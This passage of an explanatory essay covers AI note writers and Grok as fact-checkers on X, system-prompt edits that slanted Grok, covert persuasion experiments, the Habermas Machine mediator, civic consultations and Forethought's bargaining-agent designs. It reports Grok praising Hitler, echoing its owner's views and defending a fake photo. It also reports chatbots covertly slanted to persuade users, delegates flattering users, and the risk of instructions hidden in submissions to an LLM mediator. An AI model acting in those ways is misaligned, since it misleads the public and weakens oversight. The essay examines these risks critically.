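Notes take work, and many arrive after a post has spread. On 2 September 2025, X began letting AI write them too. Anyone can build an AI writer, but it has to pass automatic checks on its 50 latest drafts before raters see its notes. For example, at least 95% of the drafts must contain working links. After that, a writer whose notes do well can submit more, up to 500 a day. Human contributors rate the AI's notes, and the algorithm treats these notes the same as notes written by people.

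Miller and colleagues at SpaceXAI report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. SpaceXAI's own writer, built on Grok, contributed the most. In June 2026 it produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. It used only 22% of the contributors' ratings, partly because it deletes notes that get poor early ratings. When it and another writer both covered a post, its note came first 60% of the time.

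On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note, liked it and saw no need to write another. It could also mean that people are losing interest in the programme. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell relative to their earlier trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. AI can solve a shortage of writers, but a shortage of human raters would be more serious, because their approval is the main reason to trust an AI's note.

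Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI note writer between November 2025 and January 2026. They compared its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. The AI's advantage was clearest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and there was little or none on posts about AI-generated content.

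Even so, X displayed only 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. At the time, AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes again had higher scores. These ratings measure how helpful contributors found the notes, and Li and Bakker didn't separately check whether the notes were true.

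A false note can also do damage before raters finish rating it. Columbia Journalism Review describes an incorrect draft note about a video of a "No Kings" protest. X never approved the draft, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that has since disappeared.

SpaceXAI's AI note writer has to follow the same rules as its competitors, and the company has published the writer's code. If the writer produced slanted notes, raters could reject them. It would be harder to notice if the company set the writer to skip certain posts, because raters can only judge notes that exist. Volunteers and rival AI writers could still cover those posts, which is a good reason not to let one company's software replace them.

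### Asking Grok

When a user tags Grok in a reply to a post and asks "Is this true?", Grok answers in public without needing anyone's agreement first. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports more than 1.5 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and Perplexity, another chatbot on X, between February and September 2025.

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compared Grok with Community Notes on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Only 3.3% of these posts had a displayed note. This comparison is a little unfair to Community Notes, because Grok judged about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be true, and X doesn't display notes that confirm a post. But even if every displayed note was on a post that Grok judged false, nearly 90% of those posts had none.

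However, Grok's answers reach fewer people than displayed notes, which appear under the post for everyone. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that the answers typically had small audiences. Readers also can't easily check Grok's reasons. In the sample that Wack and Warren used, only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

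Grok's accuracy is hard to measure because professional fact-checkers often disagree with each other. In an early version of their study, Renault and colleagues had fact-checkers assess 100 posts. Grok agreed with them 54.5% of the time, compared with 64% agreement among the fact-checkers. In a later version with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, the figures were 57.9% for Grok 3 and 59.3% for the fact-checkers. Grok came close to the human rate, but the fact-checkers may have disagreed about borderline cases while Grok got some easy ones wrong.

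In September 2026, Grok repeatedly said that an altered photograph of Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping was authentic, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot said it didn't have enough evidence.

Copilot's answer at least came with a caveat about its limits. Readers can't tell whether a single confident answer is a guess, so a fact-checking service should probably choose a model that indicates when it can't answer reliably, even if another model answers slightly more questions correctly.

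Better evidence also helps. A team led by Matthew DeVerna tested 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises the results in its title. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact questioned chatbots before and after publishing its own articles. Grok and one Gemini model used the articles to correct their answers about fake images of Earth, but two other Gemini models kept giving wrong answers.

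Chatbots still need people to investigate new claims. Musk laid off many of Twitter's fact-checking staff after buying the company in 2022, and Meta has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. If other organisations also stop funding fact-checking, chatbots will have less of it to draw on.

### Whether people believe the answers

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) found that AI fact-checks could make people worse at judging headlines. People believed true headlines less when the AI wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when the AI was unsure about them. Fact-checks by humans improved people's judgement.

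Results since then have been more encouraging. In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew that Grok had written them. Telling people that a fact-check came from Perplexity didn't have this effect. This limits how much Grok can help people settle an argument, since each side can dismiss it as favoring the other.

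The danger that DeVerna and colleagues identified remains. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people talked with politically slanted chatbots. The conversations changed how much they trusted headlines, largely regardless of whether they shared the chatbot's politics, and even when the chatbot was wrong. Anyone who can deliberately make a popular fact-checker give wrong answers might therefore mislead some of its users.

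### What happened when Grok's instructions changed

A chatbot's owner can change its behaviour by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This is much faster and cheaper than retraining the model.

In February 2025, users discovered that a new instruction had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee it had recently hired from OpenAI, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, an employee had added material on the subject to the system prompt without permission, and xAI soon removed it.

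Some later changes followed complaints from Musk. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. Fortune (2025) reported that by early July, Grok's instructions described media viewpoints as biased and encouraged "politically incorrect" claims as long as Grok could substantiate them. Grok then told The New York Times that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016.

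That same month, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction to be politically incorrect, but restored it within days. The programmer Simon Willison found that Grok sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025).

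The New York Times measured the effect of the instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under each of several past system prompts. By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which didn't have these instructions, gave more neutral answers, so the instructions seem to explain much of the slant. But xAI couldn't reliably use them to make Grok say what Musk wanted without also making it say things that embarrassed him.

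Community Notes would be harder to slant in this way. X could change the display threshold or shut the programme down, but outsiders can reproduce the algorithm's decisions from its public code and data (*Rescuing Counterspeech*, 2024). They could therefore check whether X had followed its own rules. With Grok, outsiders mostly have to notice that the answers have become strange. They did notice in each of these cases, but nobody knows how many others they missed.

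### How far a slanted chatbot moves opinion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much influence a chatbot's owner could gain by secretly slanting it. The researchers built an assistant and gave it to 3,160 registered voters. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned some of these voters to a version that argued against their views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others kept the normal assistant for another eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their views.

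After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved support for a $1,500 monthly UBI by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. A more sensitive measure combining three questions showed a small, barely detectable shift. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never saw UBI come up. But people who were more likely to give it chances to mention UBI weren't persuaded more, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. Some people also noticed, and they rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

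A fact-checker has more opportunities to influence political views than a general chatbot, because its users bring up politics themselves. Bobek and colleagues classed 38% of their Grok exchanges as political, whereas Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that fewer than 6% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues during a week in September 2026. The 1-point result may therefore understate how much a slanted Grok could influence the people who consult it.

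The 21-point result probably overstates how much Grok changes opinions on X. Velez and colleagues measured that effect immediately after a full conversation, whereas many people on X ask Grok one question and read one reply. Chen, Kalla and Le also found Grok the least persuasive of the seven models they tested in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Opinions about UBI may also be unusually easy to change, since many Americans haven't thought much about it.

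The number of people who use the chatbot matters as much as how persuasive it is. Suppose 10% of the voters in a referendum ask a slanted chatbot about it. If the chatbot moves their support by 1 point, the result shifts by 0.1 points, which would matter only in an extremely close vote. If it moves their support by 21 points, the result shifts by 2.1 points, which could decide many referendums.

An owner might also want to avoid criticism, not just persuade people on policy. The instruction of February 2025 protected Musk and Trump from a criticism that Grok would otherwise have made. Even if that changed nobody's vote, it removed one of the main benefits of a public fact-checker, its ability to embarrass the powerful.

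### Checking tools beyond one platform

The research organisation Forethought has proposed tools that would do some of this work across the whole internet. The proposals are part of the series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), and Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes them in detail.

The first, "community notes for everything", would have a browser display a short note beside a misleading claim on any website. AI would write the notes and predict which ones a broad range of readers would find helpful, so that a note could appear before many people had rated it. Forethought estimates that a note on a tweet-length text would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Relying on predictions would weaken the protection that human raters give Community Notes. A company that both runs the system and trains the predictor could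 slant which notes appear first, and readers' ratings would correct this only later.

Reliability tracking would assess people and organisations by their past statements. An AI system would collect a politician's public statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then compare the claims with primary sources and check whether the predictions came true and the promises were kept. Forethought estimates that this would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person, depending on thoroughness. Ordinary voters could then look up a record that previously only a well-funded campaign could have compiled. Vague statements would be hard to score, and people with bad scores might sue or set up rival trackers that score them favourably. To address these problems, Forethought proposes publishing the method so that anyone can inspect it.

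With provenance tracing, a reader could click on a claim and follow it back through its citations to the original data. This would expose circular sourcing, where several articles appear to confirm a statistic but got it from each other. Tracing would take many steps, and an LLM's errors could build up across them. The system would also be hard to get started, because it would be much less useful until it covered many documents.

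Forethought thinks these tools could make it harder to gain power by manipulating people's views, but recognises that most people won't go looking for them. One solution is to build them into browsers and social networks people already use. That would put them under the control of companies like X again, unless outsiders can test what the companies have done. Forethought suggests a test in which someone asks an AI model the same question twice, changing only which company or political side a position belongs to, and looks for a consistent bias in favour of the model's maker. Journalists could run this test on Grok every time its instructions change.

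## AI mediators in public deliberation

A fact-checker can help people agree about what a new road would cost, but they may still disagree about whether to build it. Settling that kind of dispute by discussion is slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give the example of the US formula for allocating donated kidneys. The process took 20 years, with many rounds of consultation in which patients, doctors and others argued over the formula. Both doctors and patient groups praised the result.

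An AI mediator collects people's opinions and drafts text they might all accept. It could help tenants or residents who can't afford a professional organiser to work out a common position in an afternoon. They would still need to get a landlord or a government to act on it.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024 and many later designs build on. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

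Participants work in groups of about five and never talk to each other directly. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. An LLM drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats this to produce several winners, and the participants rank those themselves.
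6. Each person criticises the top statement, the machine drafts revised versions, and the participants rank again.

Suppose the group has three people and the LLM writes only three drafts. Draft A would lower the voting age for all elections, draft B would lower it for local elections first, and draft C would keep it at 18. The second model predicts these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
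| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | A | C |
| Carla | C | B | A |

Counting first choices would give a three-way tie. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. Ben and Carla prefer B to A, and Ann and Ben prefer B to C. B wins both comparisons two to one and is selected, although only Ben ranks it first. The method also keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful because an LLM may write the same compromise in several ways.

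The result depends on the predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that Ben prefers A to B, A wins by beating both other drafts. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that such mistakes may be more common for people who don't write in standard English. Ben can still object in his critique, but he has to argue against a draft that won because of a preference he doesn't hold.

### What the experiments found

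The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, of whom 439 took part in the comparison with human mediators. In that comparison, one randomly chosen person in each group of six wrote statements for the others and earned a bonus when the group preferred them. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and the comparison left out the criticism stage. The machine's speed may matter more than its small advantage, since it wrote statements in seconds rather than minutes, and most groups of tenants or residents have no mediator at all.

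Criticism improved the statements. In the three main experiments, participants chose the revised version over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might simply have favoured the later version, so in another test Tessler and colleagues gave the machine the criticisms for some revisions but not others. Participants ranked the revisions that used the criticisms higher.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points, and one that splits three to two scores 20. Scores rose by about eight points on average after deliberation. In one experiment, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Scores didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. But views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's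 statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, whether human or AI.

The statements gave minority opinions at least their proportional weight. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. An analysis that placed each text on a scale between the two sides found that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But people's own views more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds where groups disagreed, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

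The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
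| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and weaker for the others. Opinions on Brexit didn't move. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts, although their test could have missed a small effect.

Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, but the one that used the Habermas Machine didn't. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine doesn't inform its participants, so organisers need another way to inform them. Otherwise, a group could reach a fair compromise between mistaken beliefs.

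### From five people to a thousand

A human mediator can keep track of five opinions, so AI should be more useful in larger groups. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten people. The AI would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could check the statements at every level for claims that nobody made, which would be much easier than checking a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

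Passing one agreed statement from each table up to the next level could disadvantage minorities who are scattered across the tables. If 100 residents need wheelchair ramps and one sits at each table, every table might leave out the ramps as one person's concern. If the same 100 people sat together, they would fill ten tables. Organisers could reduce this problem by passing up objections along with the agreed statement.

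Participants also have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining limit on participation and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but the Habermas Machine seems to have made groups less divided by leading participants to reconsider their own views, and people who send a representative may not do that.

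### Bowling Green's online town hall

Governments have mostly used AI for simpler tasks than writing a joint statement. In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, home to the city of Bowling Green, spent 33 days asking residents what the area should become by 2050. Nearly 8,000 people submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them through Polis, the software Buterin recommends.

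Sensemaker, a tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, then used the company's Gemini model to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and summarise them. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* estimates that this saved 28 days of work. About 5% of the county's roughly 150,000 people took part, though the article compares the turnout to one in ten residents of Bowling Green. The average participant voted on about 130 ideas, or 3% of the total.

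The consultation reached people who had found ordinary meetings useless or impossible to attend. In Woodruff and Carlson's *How a Kentucky community is using AI*, Laura Torres, who lives in a Habitat for Humanity house, praises being able to answer during a work break. Dore Hunt, a dairy farmer, had stopped following planning decisions because development seemed certain to go ahead whatever she said, but the consultation got her involved again.

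It is much less clear whether the consultation changed any decision. About 100 local leaders in eight volunteer groups reviewed the public's ideas alongside their own. In April 2026 they recommended nine priorities to Warren County's governing body in the county's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). The priorities include a coordinated story about the region, programmes to attract talent and a larger convention centre. Housing and transport share one priority with land use and farming.

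The riverfront is the clearest case where the consultation may have changed a decision. More than 80% of the feedback on redeveloping it was positive, according to Doug Gorman, the county's chief executive, in Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* Gorman used the result to seek federal money. The city put another $4 million into a riverfront park in its next budget, and construction began in 2026. But city staff had already presented concept plans for part of the park in January 2025, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *Riverfront Park moves ahead with $4M allocation* (2025). In WNKY's *Phase one for River Front Park begins* (2026), the project's leaders say they had been talking about it for years. The consultation may have helped with funding, but it mostly endorsed something officials already wanted.

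### Engaged California

California has run three consultations on its Engaged California platform since February 2025. Staff at the state's Office of Data and Innovation turn residents' comments into data and look for common ground, according to the office's *California wants to hear from you on AI*.

In the first consultation, people affected by the Los Angeles fires were asked what they needed for recovery. More than 900 people wrote over 1,300 comments and weighed 19 policy options. In a Miami Herald article, the programme's director and a co-author credit the resulting plan with shaping decisions to bury power lines, set fire-resistant building standards and speed up permits. A government might well take these steps after a fire without a public consultation.

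The second was for the state's own workers. According to Qoshe's *Good news* (2026), all 247,000 had access, and participants developed 2,600 ideas, some of which the state is acting on. According to ACSS's *"Engaged California" Deliberative Democracy Survey Results* (2026), about 1,400 took part, which is fewer than one in 150. Officials had good reasons to adopt these ideas, since most were meant to make the government faster and smarter.

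The third consultation, on AI policy, was open to every Californian from May 2026. The most supported themes were holding AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) says the recommendations will "help guide" policy. Governor Gavin Newsom released the report in October and leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what happens to most of the recommendations.

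### Taiwan's assembly on scam adverts

The strongest claim that an assembly changed the law comes from Taiwan, where fraudsters were using deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos, in online adverts. In 2024 the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, according to Audrey Tang, then the digital minister. That March, 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 groups, according to Participedia, a database of public participation projects. Tang says AI only facilitated the discussion, and that participants had to persuade the others in their group before an idea could go further.

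More than 85% approved the resulting package. Tang says it included making social media companies liable for losses and slowing connections to their videos instead of censoring them. The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill in May, and the legislature passed it in July. The law imposes large fines on platforms that don't remove fake and misleading content, such as videos of celebrities promoting products they don't endorse, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. Tang cites official figures showing that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025.

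Tang helped to lead this effort and has an interest in its success. Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of people who worked in the digital sector, so the full assembly wasn't quite the statistical copy of the population that Tang describes. The government also had a broader plan and might have acted against the platforms even without the assembly. Lo (2024) reports that the cabinet approved the bill alongside others on money laundering, communications surveillance and investigators' use of technology.

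Still, the case suggests that deliberation can have force when the government shares the participants' goals and has the power to act on them. The assembly asked for limits on large companies, which the government also wanted and could enforce with fines. A request that the government give up some of its own powers would have been a harder test.

### Who frames the agreement

Someone has to choose the question before a mediator can look for agreement. Bowling Green asked how to plan for growth, but Hunt might have preferred to ask how much growth to allow. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Palomo Hernández that a system's training data, its goal and its way of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. The LLM's maker also influences which compromises appear in the drafts. If a state used a Google model to summarise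 what residents want done about AI companies, Google would have an interest in the wording.

Open tools partly address this. Polis and Sensemaker are open source, and DeepMind has published the Habermas Machine's questions and the participants' responses. But the model that summarises the comments, such as Gemini, can be closed even when the program that organises them is open. A county could rerun the same comments through an open-weight model from another developer and publish both summaries, so that residents could see if one left out a popular demand and ask why.

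Opening a deliberation to everyone helps less if AI mediation deters some people from joining. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation that AI would facilitate, especially if they were sceptical of AI. This would be most damaging in a consultation about AI, because the people most worried about the subject would be the most likely to stay out.

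### Agreement that hides a conflict

In Bowling Green, more than half of the ideas had over 80% support, though nobody had to choose between them. The result may show that neighbours have more in common than they thought, but it does not settle conflicts between popular ideas. If 80% of residents want more affordable housing and 80% want to protect farmland, at least 60% want both, and the county still has to decide whether to use a particular field for housing or farming.

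A mediator that rewards broad approval can make this worse by favouring vague wording. A landlord and 500 tenants could all endorse a statement that repairs should be prompt and charges fair, but still disagree about whether an $80 cleaning charge is fair. The landlord would still hold the deposits. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also discusses Volpe, who objects that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus.

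Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear account of where people disagree. A statement could record that everyone wants quick repairs but that the landlord and the tenants disagree about who should pay for cleaning. Such a statement would be much more useful in a negotiation, and organisers could require every statement to include the main disagreement.

Private mediation also makes it harder for tenants to act together. They may need to withhold rent, and each will do so only if she trusts the others to do the same. Tenants who have only written to a machine haven't had a chance to build that trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation. For tenants, that could mean using AI to prepare for a tenants' meeting.

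Tools that help the public coordinate can also help the powerful do so. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes an AI mediator that would privately interview up to 300 people and suggest next steps, but warns that coordination tools could also help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup.

### Lying to the mediator

The Habermas Machine relies on people writing what they really think. In the voting-age example, Ann could claim that a trial in local elections would be worse than no change. The model would then rank her preferences A, C, B. B would still beat A, and A would still beat C, but C would now beat B. Each would win by two to one, so the vote would be tied. If the machine broke the tie at random, Ann would have a one-in-three chance of getting A, but also a one-in-three chance of getting C, which she likes least. The lie is worth the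 risk only if she values B at less than the midpoint between A and C.

Participants in an experiment have little reason to lie about their opinions. A developer with millions at stake would have more reason, and could learn through repeated use which lies work. Participants could also hide instructions to the LLM in the opinions they submit, or pose as many people, as some campaigns do with fake public comments. Inviting people at random, as Taiwan did, makes impersonation harder.

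Forethought suggests that transparency may be enough to protect against abuse, because people could search the record for it. But some people are honest with a mediator only because their answers are private. A tenant, for example, may not want her landlord to read hers. Organisers could publish the opinions without names, though a landlord might use an LLM to work out who wrote them. For sensitive disputes, it would be safer to let an independent auditor read the originals.

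### Getting an agreement acted on

Even an honest and well-worded agreement leaves the decision with whoever already had the power to make it. DeepMind's researchers don't intend the Habermas Machine's statements to be binding, and Warren County and California asked only for advice. Officials can adopt the recommendations they like, ignore the rest, and still cite the consultation as evidence that they listened.

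A duty to respond would make this harder. The government would have to accept or reject each recommendation by a deadline, give reasons, and later report what it had done. California took a step towards this with AB 2103, which became law in September 2026 and made Engaged California permanent (CalMatters, *AB 2103*, 2026). An analysis of the bill describes reports that would cover each consultation's recommendations and the follow-up to those of earlier years (California Legislature, *AB 2103*). Journalists could use these reports to find recommendations that were never acted on. But the state office chooses the topics (GovBuddy, *AB 2103*, 2026), so it can avoid questions that would embarrass the government. Letting residents add topics by petition would reduce that control.

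A government with only a duty to respond to a proposal can still refuse it and accept the criticism, but a binding vote removes that option. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and in 2018 the government put the change to a referendum, which passed. The assembly was small and unelected, so the referendum also gave everyone else a say. An AI mediator could help draft the proposal for such a vote, provided people can read the final text and reject it.

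Tenants can't pass laws, but where rent strikes are legal, they can vote on whether to withhold rent until the landlord agrees to their terms. An AI mediator would help them decide what to ask for, and the landlord would have a reason to respond because refusing would cost money.

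## AI agents that bargain and shop for individuals

A company's customers usually don't know who the other customers are, so they rarely bargain as a group, even when they all want the same thing. AI agents could find those people, negotiate a joint position and help them keep to it. They could also haggle or shop for individuals. But companies can use agents too, and Amazon is trying to keep some of its customers' agents off its site.

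### Why three companies organise more easily than a thousand customers

Suppose three companies supply broadband to a town of 1,000 households, and each charges $5 a month more than it would if customers pushed back. Together, the households lose $60,000 a year, and each company gains $20,000. The households could offer to move together to whichever company cuts its price. But someone would have to find them, get them to agree on terms, and keep them from leaving the group when a company offers a few of them a private discount. If that takes $80 worth of effort per household, the total is $80,000, more than the households would save in a year.

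Three companies that want to oppose a price cap, for example, can organise much more easily than 1,000 households can. The companies can all talk to each other in three conversations, while the households would need 499,500, or 1,000 if they all went through one organiser.

Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Hammond used Coase's work on them to explain the size of governments, but they also explain why some groups never form. Coase argued that if bargaining were free, people would reach any deal that left them all better off. In practice, they reach a deal only if the gain exceeds the cost of arranging it. If agents cut that cost from $80 to $5 per household, the town could save $60,000 at a cost of $5,000.

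Even when conversations take less effort, people are still tempted to let others do the work. As the economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965, a member of a small group keeps a large share of whatever the group wins. Each broadband company gets a third of the benefit from its lobbying, while each household gets a thousandth of the benefit from its own.

Agents could help people bargain as a group by making conditional promises for them, such as to switch supplier only if 600 other households do. Forethought mentions a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a small bonus to everyone who signed if too few people join, so that signing is worthwhile whether or not the plan succeeds.

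### Finding partners, making deals and enforcing them

Forethought's designs cover each of these steps. For finding partners, it proposes "background networking", in which each user lets an AI helper read their posts, searches and chatbot history and build a private profile of what they want. Helpers then search a shared registry that reveals just enough about other people to show whether a match is worth exploring. Forethought notes that tyrants have always tried to limit people's power to network. But a registry of what everyone wants would also be very useful for surveillance, and if it were completely private, criminals could use it to find each other. Forethought hasn't found a good way to avoid both problems.

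To reach a deal, each side would have an AI delegate that asks its user about their priorities and negotiates through a neutral mediator. The delegate would then bring its user a proposal and explain why it couldn't get more. Forethought says that today's systems aren't secure enough for high-stakes negotiations, and that a delegate may please its user in the short term instead of serving their interests. It suggests starting with questions such as what temperature to keep an office.

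To enforce a contract, the parties could agree to send disputes to an AI arbitrator, which would collect the records, interview both sides and explain its decision. The arbitrator could also release money held in escrow. A party who disagreed with the decision could pay a small fee for a deeper review, or a larger fee for a human review.

Cheap arbitration could make it worthwhile for the tenant facing an $80 cleaning charge to contest it. Contesting it cost her $100, but if arbitration cost $5 and she had an even chance of winning, she would gain $35 on average. However, the landlord writes the lease and could pick the arbitrator, and Forethought acknowledges that nobody can yet build an arbitrator whose neutrality both sides can verify.

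Forethought also wants AI to help citizens check what institutions say about themselves. Its example is the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of its faulty Horizon computer system. Under the proposal, an institution would deposit its internal records in a sealed environment, where AI would compare them with its public statements. The AI would report contradictions to an oversight body without revealing the confidential records.

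This design would probably do the most to constrain an actor with concentrated power, but it depends on that actor handing over honest records. Forethought expects continuous access would need new laws, which institutions may resist. A more modest first step is a tool for US inspectors general, who already have legal access to agencies' files. It would check whether an agency had good grounds for withholding documents from the public.

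### Cartels, coups and early access

The confidential tools seem the easiest to misuse for the price-fixing and coup plots that Forethought worries about, because they solve problems that have always made conspiracies difficult.

A cartel's members have to trust each other not to offer secret discounts. One of Forethought's designs is an AI auditor that inspects a company's private data, answers agreed questions about it and then deletes its copy. Three broadband companies could use it to confirm that none was undercutting the others, and leave investigators very little to find. An officer who wants to join a coup takes a huge risk by asking colleagues about it. A private matchmaking service could introduce the plotters to each other before any of them had to approach a colleague.

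The rich may also get these tools first. Complex negotiations can use a lot of computing power, and companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. Forethought expects governments and large public groups to adopt the tools more slowly.

Forethought still favours speeding up some versions of these tools, partly because people could use them to organise against cartels and coups, and partly because it thinks someone will build them anyway. But it considers it an open question whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Developers could make a good outcome more likely by starting with tools that work in public. These would suit a thousand households pledging to switch broadband supplier, but not a cartel, which needs secrecy.

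### The deals that even a neutral mediator misses

Even if negotiation were inexpensive, some worthwhile deals would fail because people have reasons to hide what they would accept. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under some fairly ordinary conditions, no mediator can fully solve this problem.

Suppose a woman is selling a used bike. Only she knows the lowest price she would accept, and only the buyer knows the highest price they would pay. Each thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A mediator asks both for their limits and, if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, sets the price halfway between them.

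If *c* is $40 and *v* is $60, honest answers give a price of $50. But the buyer could say $52 and pay only $46, and the seller could gain by exaggerating in the other direction. In a standard solution to this game, where neither can expect to do better by changing tactics, they report

buyer's answer = (2/3)*v* + $8.33

seller's answer = (2/3)*c* + $25.

The buyer offers $48.33 and the seller asks for $51.67, so the mediator finds no deal, even though both would have been happy with $50. With these tactics, they trade only when the most the buyer would pay is at least $25 higher than the least the seller would accept.

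In this example, perfect trading would produce an average gain of $16.67 per pair. The best possible rule produces $14.06, about 84% of that, and a cleverer mediator can't do better on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies whenever both sides can walk away, no outsider subsidises the deal, and neither can be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile. Forethought accepts this limit and aims for mediators under which lying is rarely useful or is hard to get right.

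Agents could reduce the loss by finding more buyers and sellers, since someone who exaggerates will then lose the deal to a competitor. The loss also disappears if one side learns the other's limit, but that side can then take nearly all the gain. If the seller's agent learns from the buyer's browsing history that he would pay $60, it can hold out for $59. A buyer's agent therefore has to keep his limit secret, including from any company that might sell that information.

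### What happens when one side has a better agent
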